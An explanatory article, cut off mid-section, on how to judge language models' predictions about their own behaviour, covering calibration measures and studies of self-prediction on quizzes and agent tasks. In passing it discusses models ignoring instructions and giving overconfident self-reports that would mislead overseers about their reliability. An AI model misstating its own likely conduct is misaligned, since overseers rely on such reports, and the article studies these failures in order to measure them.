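# Should language models' predictions about their own behavior be unbiased or calibrated?

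## What it means for a self-prediction to be right

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train it on vast amounts of writing, tune it to follow instructions, and offer it as a chatbot or as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. As people give these systems more work, they also ask them to predict their own behavior, such as whether they will answer a question correctly, refuse a request, finish a job without help, or delete a file they were told to leave alone.

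A self-prediction here is a model's forecast of its own later output or behavior, which someone can check against what the model then does. The overseer is the person, team or system that uses the forecast to decide whether to allow, review or block something.

Researchers have run many such checks, and their results can look contradictory, partly because "right" has several meanings. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is right on average, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Similarly, the same set of a language model's predictions about itself can pass one test and fail another.

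### What the developers ask for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a published description of how the company wants Claude to behave. The version of January 21, 2026 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to predict its own behaviors accurately on request, but does not specify what would count as accurate.

Separately, under the heading of honesty, they ask Claude to be calibrated, in a passage that contains two ideas. The first is that Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", so its confidence should match the world. The second is that Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, so what it says should match what it believes. A model that faithfully reports 90% confidence in claims but is wrong about four in ten of them satisfies the second and fails the first.

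A model can sincerely predict its own behavior and still be wrong. Askell and colleagues want people to be able to trust what AI systems tell them about themselves, but they also allow that training may leave Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it isn't aware of. Sincerity is also hard to check from outside, but an overseer can measure how well a model's predictions match its behavior, so that match is the part worth defining carefully.

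The January text appears to be current. In late November 2026, the web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still had nearly the same preface and showed no sign of a newer version.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of intended model behavior. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", which comes close to asking for self-predictions. But the sections on honesty and uncertainty contain no instruction for a model to forecast what it will do. In their closest example, the model writes a poem whose lines must each have 9 or 13 syllables and warns that the user may want to double-check the count, so it is judging finished work rather than predicting its behavior.

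Two other details in that version affect how self-predictions can be graded. By default, OpenAI wanted models to express uncertainty in conversational language ("I think", "It might be"), without percentages unless a user or developer requested them. To score a word like "probably" with a formula, someone must first decide what number it stands for. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It did not specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so the ranking does not settle how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. If the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.2 and −1, a confident answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one when the chance of being right is above 80%. Changing the −1 to −10 preserves the ranking but raises that threshold to 98%.

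OpenAI has revised the document several times since. The August 18, 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The October 29 revision, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganized the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also describes a new section on oversight, under which the model should make its actions legible and flag evidence of misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that depart from what people intended.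 An overseer could reasonably want the model to forecast its own behavior as part of this, though flagging misalignment after the fact would also satisfy the section.

### Why there is a rate to predict

Predictions about a language model's behavior need probabilities because the model's text is usually drawn at random. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the probabilities at every later step depend on it.

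Chance differences in the first few words can decide the whole answer. Suppose that, after some borderline request, a model has a 0.3 probability of opening with a refusal and a 0.7 probability of opening with a helpful answer, and that it rarely switches once it has started. About three runs in ten will end in a refusal, even though the model and prompt are the same. Chance can matter even more in long tasks. If an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each of 20 independent steps, it will complete all 20 without error in about 67% of runs.

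Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, removes most of this variation but often not all of it. Rounding errors can differ slightly between runs on shared hardware, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. An agent's environment can also change, for example when a search returns different pages or a website times out.

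The *actual rate* is how often a model shows a behavior when someone runs the same prompt or situation many times. It depends on the model's settings as well as the model. Raising the temperature, adding a tool or rewording the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) may change the rate. If everything is fixed, including the seed of the random number generator, only one outcome is possible and the rate is either 0 or 1. A self-prediction therefore has a definite target only once someone has specified which runs count.

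Evaluators have to estimate the actual rate of a behavior by running the prompt repeatedly. The typical error of the estimate is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the rate and n is the number of runs. With a rate of 0.5 and ten runs, the error is about 0.16, so if a model forecasts 0.5 and then shows the behavior in seven of ten runs, that is little evidence of a bad forecast. With a rate of 0.1 and a hundred runs, the error is 0.03.

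The forecast can also vary, because the model samples it too. A model asked in ten new conversations how likely it is to refuse a request may give ten somewhat different numbers. Experimenters can average them, but an overseer who asks once has only one sample.

### Four standards

Here r is the actual rate on a prompt, and p is the probability the model gives in advance. The standards below differ only in the group of runs over which forecast and behavior must agree.

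Take the widest group first, all the cases together. Self-predictions are *mean-unbiased* over a set of cases if

average p = average r.

The *signed bias* is the average predicted probability p minus the average actual rate r. A negative value means that the model underestimates how often it does the behavior. If a model predicts a 20% chance of refusing on average but refuses 35% of the time, its signed bias is −0.15.

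Now sort the cases by the forecast they received, and require agreement within each pile. Self-predictions are *calibrated across cases* if, for every value of p that the model uses,

average r among the cases given p = p.

The model should succeed on 70% of the prompts where it put its chance of success at 70%. People usually mean this when they call a weather forecaster or a machine-learning system calibrated.

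Narrow the group again, to repeated runs of a single prompt. Self-predictions are *distributionally calibrated* if

p = r on every prompt.

When a behavior has more than two possible outcomes, such as which of four options the model will pick, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and each probability must match the rate at which that outcome occurs.

The smallest possible group is a single run. *Per-instance accuracy* is the share of individual runs whose outcome the model predicted correctly. It requires a yes-or-no forecast, so if the model gave a probability, the experimenter usually counts anything above 0.5 as a yes.

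Distributional calibration guarantees calibration across cases. If each forecast equals the rate on its own prompt, then every prompt with a forecast of 0.7 has a rate of 0.7, so the average rate across those prompts is also 0.7.

Calibration across cases in turn guarantees mean-unbiasedness. Suppose a model forecasts a rate of 0.7 for 20 prompts. If it is calibrated, the actual rates for those prompts average 0.7, so the rates and the forecasts both sum to 14. The two sums match in every group of prompts that share a forecast, so they match over the whole set, and so do the averages.

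Neither implication runs backward, and an example with numbers shows why.

### Four forecasters and a hundred prompts

Imagine 100 prompts. On 50 of them the model shows some behavior at an actual rate of 0.9, and on the other 50 at a rate of 0.1. The overall rate is therefore 0.5. Four forecasters each give a probability for every prompt:

- The flat forecaster always gives 0.5.
- The exact forecaster gives 0.9 on the high-rate prompts and 0.1 on the low-rate ones.
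- The rounding forecaster gives 1 and 0.
- The reversed forecaster gives 0.1 on the high-rate prompts and 0.9 on the low-rate ones.

All four forecasters' predictions average 0.5, so all four are mean-unbiased. The reversed forecaster meets this standard because its overstatements on half the prompts cancel its understatements on the other half, even though its answers would mislead an overseer on every prompt.

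Only the flat and exact forecasters are calibrated across cases. The flat forecaster predicts 50% for all 100 prompts, and the behavior occurs in half of those runs. The rounding forecaster is not calibrated, because the behavior occurs in only 90% of the cases where it predicted the behavior with certainty. Only the exact forecaster meets the standard of distributional calibration, since the flat one is wrong by 0.4 on every prompt.

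Real models fail every test to some degree, so pass or fail is too coarse a measure and researchers use scores instead. Three scores are common in this literature.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is computed by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by the number of cases in each. The flat and exact forecasters have an ECE of 0. The rounding forecaster is off by 0.1 in both of its groups, so its ECE is 0.1. The reversed forecaster has an ECE of 0.8.

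*Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate cases where the behavior occurs from cases where it does not, whatever their overall level. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the behavior received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run without it, counting ties as half. The flat forecaster scores 0.5, which means no separation. The exact and rounding forecasters both score 0.9 because they rank the prompts in the same order. The reversed forecaster scores 0.1.

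The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. On a high-rate prompt, the exact forecaster is off by 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. By symmetry, its expected score on a low-rate prompt is also 0.09.

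| Forecaster | Signed bias | Calibrated across cases | Distributionally calibrated | Per-instance accuracy | Discrimination | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0.5 always) | 0 | Yes | No | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exact (0.9 / 0.1) | 0 | Yes | Yes | 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Rounding (1 / 0) | 0 | No | No | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Reversed (0.1 / 0.9) | 0 | No | No | 10% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

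(The flat forecaster's 50% assumes that it settles its ties by guessing.)

The Brier scores have a structure that explains them. For a prompt with actual rate r and forecast p, the expected score is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p². Multiply that out and rearrange, and it becomes

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The left-hand term is the squared error of the forecast. The right-hand term is the randomness of the behavior, which does not depend on the forecast and equals 0.09 on every prompt in this example. The flat forecaster adds 0.16 to that minimum, the rounding forecaster adds 0.01, and the reversed forecaster adds 0.64.

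The forecast that minimizes the expected Brier score is therefore always the actual rate, which matters when developers use the score as a training reward. Brier scores from different sets of prompts are comparable only if their lowest achievable expected scores are similar. A perfect forecaster would score 0.09 here, but 0 on prompts where the model always does the same thing.

ECE can also mislead. It depends on how wide the experimenter makes the groups. If all 100 cases go into one group, ECE falls to the size of the signed bias, so the reversed forecaster scores a perfect 0. Small samples raise ECE. With one run per prompt, the exact forecaster would typically score around 0.03 by chance alone. The flat forecaster also scores 0, so a low ECE doesn't require any information about particular prompts.

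Discrimination does not measure the errors that signed bias and ECE detect. A forecaster that gives 0.02 on the high-rate prompts and 0.01 on the low-rate ones sorts them as well as the exact forecaster does, with a discrimination of 0.9, but understates the behavior's rate by 0.485 on average. An overseer could use those predictions to decide which prompts to look at first, but would be badly misinformed about whether there is a problem.

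A model can discriminate well without any special knowledge of itself, because most AI agents might show the behavior on the same prompts and the model might only be describing agents. A useful control is the generic-agent question, which is the same question asked about AI agents in general instead of the model answering. If the two sets of forecasts match the model's behavior equally well, the self-prediction may still be a good forecast, but it has added nothing beyond general knowledge.

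The flat forecaster's calibration also depends on the mix of prompts, which the table does not show. If the model and the forecasts stay the same but the test set has 80 high-rate prompts and 20 low-rate ones, the overall rate rises to 0.74, and the flat forecaster understates it by 0.24. The exact forecaster is still right. In general, a forecaster that is mean-unbiased on every subset of prompts must be distributionally calibrated, because a single prompt is also a subset. Mean-unbiasedness and calibration across cases are properties of a model on a particular test set, and the prompts people send after release rarely match that set.

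### What randomness rules out

None of the four forecasters gets above 90% accuracy, and no other forecaster could expect to. The best guess on a prompt with rate r is the more common outcome, which occurs in a share of runs equal to the larger of r and 1 − r. Expected accuracy is therefore at most 90% when the rate is 0.9 and 50% when it is 0.5, even for a forecaster that knows the model's exact probabilities.

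Expected accuracy can therefore be 100% only if every rate is 0 or 1. Correct yes-or-no predictions, written as 1 or 0, then equal the rate on every prompt, so they also meet all the other standards.

A forecaster can get a perfect score on a finite test by luck, even if the behavior varies. If the more likely outcome for each of 100 prompts occurs 99% of the time, the best forecaster has about a 37% chance of a perfect score when each prompt is run once. If it occurs 90% of the time, the chance is below 3 in 100,000. So a perfect score on a test of that size is good evidence that the behavior is fixed for practical purposes.

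A middling score is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model predicts 70% of its own outcomes correctly. Its behavior may be random, with the most common outcome on each prompt occurring 70% of the time, so no predictor could do better. Or its behavior may be fixed, and the model is wrong about itself on 30% of prompts. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to run each prompt many times and compare the score with the highest accuracy the randomness allows.

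Randomness also limits discrimination scores. The exact forecaster predicts every rate correctly but scores only 0.9, because a tenth of the runs on each kind of prompt have the less likely outcome. It would score a perfect 1 if it were judged on whether it separates high-rate prompts from low-rate ones. The score can change a good deal depending on whether an experimenter compares forecasts with single outcomes or with estimated rates, so it helps to check which one a study used.

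When questions are yes-or-no, a model can predict the rate of its behavior correctly and still match fewer individual runs than a model that overstates the rate. Suppose a model shows a behavior in 90% of runs and, asked in a separate conversation whether it will, answers "yes" 90% of the time. Its predicted rate equals the actual rate. But each answer is drawn independently of the run, so it matches a given run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the model always answered "yes", it would match 90% of runs, even though its predicted rate of 100% would be too high.

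The conflict is worse when the behavior is uncommon. Suppose the behavior is something an overseer would want to know about, such as ignoring an instruction, and its actual rate is 0.1 on each of 100 prompts. The most accurate yes-or-no forecast is "no" for every prompt, which is right about 90 times. But that forecast implies that the behavior never happens, when it will happen about ten times, so its signed bias is −0.1. Its Brier score is 0.10, only slightly worse than the 0.09 for predicting the true rate.

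A developer who asks for accurate self-predictions could want either of two incompatible answers. If someone asks Claude whether it would ignore the instruction, "no" is most likely to match the next run, but "about one time in ten" describes how often Claude ignores it across many runs. The constitution's passage on calibration favors "about one time in ten", because a flat "no" conveys more confidence than a 10% rate supports.

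## Predicting correct answers to questions

Much of the research on self-prediction concerns the simple case of whether a model will answer a question correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did much to make calibration the usual standard for these predictions, and most of the later studies described below cite it. Its models, built at Anthropic, are long out of date. The largest had 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and nearly all the experiments used *base* models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained further as assistants. The paper's two measures are still in use.

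The experimenters began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that a model put on each lettered option. The largest models' probabilities matched well with how often the options were correct, and including a few example questions in the prompt improved the match. The format mattered a good deal. When the experimenters replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

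### P(True) and P(IK)

*P(True)* is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already produced is correct. The experimenters put the answer into a new prompt, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability that the next token is (A). This needs no extra training, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated without solved examples from the same task. Almost every arithmetic answer, right or wrong, got a probability above 50%. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers to the same question also helped, though less for code and long math solutions than for short answers.

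*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. The model gives it before producing any answer, so it is a self-prediction in the full sense. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make this prediction. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and took the share of correct ones as the actual rate. If 20 were correct, the training data got 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a small component that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model so that this number predicted the labels. The training penalty, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when the forecast equals the actual rate, so they were training for distributional calibration. With 30 samples, the typical error in the measured rate is at most about 0.09.

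They also tried having the model state its confidence in words, but early experiments showed no major gain. The P(IK) values in their results therefore come from a component added to the model, not from the text it writes.

The name P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a little misleading. In an example from the researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. If it picks at random, it will be right about three times in four. A P(IK) of 0.75 would then be an excellent forecast of its success rate, even though it would describe the model's knowledge poorly.

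### What each can be checked against

An experimenter can check P(IK) on a single question by asking it 30 times and comparing the forecast with the share of correct answers. This check doesn't work for P(True), because it rates a specific proposed answer, which is either right or wrong. If the proposed answer is that James Monroe was the third US president, it is wrong however many times the experimenter runs the prompt. The rate is always 0 or 1, so a distributionally calibrated P(True) would have to be 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one. It is more reasonable to ask that P(True) be calibrated across cases.

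If a model answers a question correctly two-thirds of the time, a perfect P(IK) for that question is two-thirds. A perfect P(True) would be 1 for the correct answers and 0 for the rest, so its average would also be two-thirds. A model that rated every answer at 0.67 would have the same average, but its ratings couldn't be used to decide which answers to trust. An overseer needs P(IK) to decide whether to send the model a question, and P(True) to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

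Kadavath and colleagues did not fully use the stricter check. Their calibration charts group questions by forecast, which tests calibration across cases. For discrimination and Brier scores, they labeled each question "yes" if more than half the samples were correct and "no" otherwise. A question with a rate of 0.6 then counts as a 1, so the exact forecast of 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of 1 gets a perfect 0. Under this scoring, the rounding forecaster from the previous section would beat the exact one.

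### Larger models and new kinds of question

On trivia questions held out from training, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated, with a discrimination of 0.864. The smallest models, with 800 million parameters, had larger calibration errors. P(True) also improved with model size on almost every task.

The harder test was whether a model trained only on trivia could predict its own success on other kinds of question. The table compares it with a model trained on the first four kinds of question. Neither was trained on the math word problems.

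| Test questions | Discrimination, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | Discrimination, four kinds | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

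In arithmetic, the trivia-trained model was even better than in trivia at ranking questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its Brier score was worse because its average forecast didn't match its accuracy. On the missing-word task, its forecasts were low for every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always forecasting 0.5.

Most of these errors on new tasks were underconfident. But on the math word problems, training on more kinds of question turned underconfidence into overconfidence. An overseer who knows the size and direction of a model's bias on familiar tasks therefore can't assume that even the direction will be the same on a new one.

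P(IK) did adapt sensibly to new information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. That rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the model's P(IK) training had included no such articles.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict its own successes by recognizing that some questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training text. They compared the models' forecasts on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. For model B the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. So each model's forecasts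 did reflect something specific to that model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the exam's questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would have done about as well as either model. The result is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the similar scores suggest.

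Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, avoided that problem by measuring discrimination. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained others to make the same prediction from a different model's activations. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide an advantage. Where their results differed, the model's own activations were better by about 5% on factual questions but no better on mathematics questions.

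These results are reasonably consistent with each other. P(IK) works mostly by estimating how difficult a question is, which other models estimate similarly. It also uses a small amount of private information about which facts the model can recall.

P(True) raises the same question, since judging whether Monroe was the third president mainly takes knowledge of presidents. When Xiao and colleagues included the answers, Qwen, the stronger model, judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. An overseer who only wants to catch wrong answers may do better asking a more capable model instead of the one that wrote them.

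### What further training does to confidence

Much of the extra training that turns base models into chatbots is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects what people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models and found them badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a question with two options, that turns a probability of 97% into 80%, because odds of 32 to 1 become 32^(1/2.5), or 4 to 1. The correction lowers all such confidences without changing their order, so it can fix calibration but not discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

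OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also recorded a higher ECE after such training, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect in six open models on a multiple-choice exam. From the base models to the chat versions, average accuracy rose by about five percentage points, while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The ECE of P(True) rose too, from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B but only from 0.19 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B.

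They then presented identical answers to the chat models either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. When the models rated their confidence in words from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. The answers were the same, so the extra confidence can't reflect a difference in correctness. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

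*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models start out calibrated. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence, rather than asking the model how confident it was. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", confidence is 70%.

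Suppose that a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. It could predict its training text better by making that answer a little less likely on all such questions. Base training rewards such improvements, so a well-trained model should have few left to make. But the model can only make this adjustment if it has some estimate, before writing its first word, of how likely it is to end up at each answer, so the explanation depends on an internal self-prediction.

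The experiments mostly agree with this account. Base models from several families were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many chat models were overconfident. In one family, the model stayed fairly well calibrated after training to imitate example answers, but not after further training to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), rewarding only correct answers can also harm calibration because it doesn't penalize guessing. Base models also became miscalibrated on math when they reasoned step by step, perhaps because they can't predict where the reasoning will lead.

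Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues found that larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones when answering directly. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The two groups measured confidence differently, which may explain the disagreement.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Most users can't see a model's probabilities or sample 50 answers, so they rely on the confidence a model states. That confidence may reflect little of what the model has computed about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the pattern of activations behind their stated confidence.

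In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a signed bias of +0.09. But they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was close enough. Life tables supply the true probability for each guess, so the researchers could check every forecast individually. When a guess had to fall within one year, stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to fall within 20 years, stated confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The average correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for models trained to reason before answering and 0.48 for the rest.

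*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. The models' Brier scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

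Brier scores also reward accuracy, which complicates comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 just by stating 82.7% every time. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got only 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, but scored 0.105. The volunteer's confidence was therefore considerably more informative than Gemini's, even though their Brier scores were nearly equal.

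Stated confidence can also depend more on the model than on the answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 97.1% right on a chart-reading quiz, but their average confidence was 89% and 98%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence but got only 84.3% right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, higher confidence did not go with better answers, and for some it went with worse ones.

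Some of the newest models are underconfident and others are overconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a November study of whether models can name the author of a text, Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17.5%, but 27.0% of its answers were right. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly overconfident, with 13.9% average confidence and 10.9% accuracy, and Gemini 4 Carbon was more so, with 23.0% and 16.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. Fable's confidence was too low on average but very informative. Its answers were right 87% of the time when its confidence was at least 25%, and only about 7% of the time otherwise, judging from the published figures.

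All of these confidence figures accompany an answer. The little recent evidence on predictions made before answering, as with P(IK), suggests they are less reliable. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings were barely related to their own success.

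Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. It then tried to settle them. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine of the 87 conjectures that proved suitable (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while forecasting the actual success rate for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

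The model chose these conjectures itself. Calibrated forecasts would have stayed accurate despite this selection, since the model would still have settled 60% of the conjectures it rated at 60%. Forecasts that were only right on average over all open conjectures would have been too high for the chosen ones, because choosing conjectures with high forecasts also selects overestimates. The experiment therefore shows that the model was badly calibrated, but not how large its bias would be on conjectures that someone else picked.

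Its forecasts did contain some information. Discrimination was 0.714, though the margin of error is wide because there were only nine successes. The 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine it solved, so a mathematician who tried those first would have found almost half the solutions in a fifth of the attempts.

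## Predicting success on agent tasks

Settling a conjecture takes many steps, as do most tasks people give to agents. Failed attempts waste time and money and sometimes do damage, so predicting success before starting matters more for these tasks than for quiz questions. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests can show whether an attempt succeeded.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but the newest models it tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

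In the simplest experiment, each model read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection and gave a percentage chance of solving each one in a single attempt. It then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers warned in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

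Despite the warning, every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't reliably better on either measure. Among the Claude models, signed bias fell steadily from the weakest to the strongest, and discrimination tended to rise, but most still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

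### When failure costs money

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine consecutive contracts, each for one Python task. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence. They used 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the tasks overall were solvable.

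If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

0.5a − 0.5b dollars.

A model earns nothing if it accepts every task or accepts tasks at random, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents. To make money, a model needs forecasts that help distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, and a suitable cutoff for deciding which to accept.

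GPT 4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. Its average forecast barely moved, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also remained overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profit rose. It could already rank the tasks with some skill, and its discrimination did not improve, so the gain came from accepting fewer of them. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, mostly for the same reason. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even after a conversation full of failures.

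These decisions improved more than the forecasts did because the models were cautious. A contractor who only wanted to maximize expected profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%, but the models required a higher chance. A model whose forecasts are all 30 points too high, and which accepts only when its forecast is at least 80%, will make the same choices as a model with accurate forecasts and a cutoff of 50%. It will earn just as much, but an overseer who believes its forecasts will overestimate its chance of success.

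Each model's choices closely followed a cutoff on its own stated probability. Barkan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the models' forecasts, though wrong, honestly report whatever guides their decisions.

The contract experiment provides little evidence about whether a model knows its own particular strengths. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could sort the solved tasks from the failed ones with just a good sense of what is hard for language models in general.

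### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues' remaining experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call and again after submitting its work.

A model predicting its success on an agent task should estimate the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for this target over the probability that the latest step was correct, because many routes can lead to a working solution.

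If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, its calibrated forecasts of success must average 60% both at the start and halfway through. Individual forecasts should move apart as the agent learns how each attempt is going, but the increases and decreases must balance. If the average changes, the forecasts were wrong at some stage.

All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model's average forecast rose further as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Then their confidence also rose on the tasks they went on to fail, and discrimination fell below where it had started. For several of them, discrimination recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work. Models that reasoned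 before acting did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a drift in the opposite direction. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. A separate copy of the same model read each attempt when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and estimated its chance of success each time.

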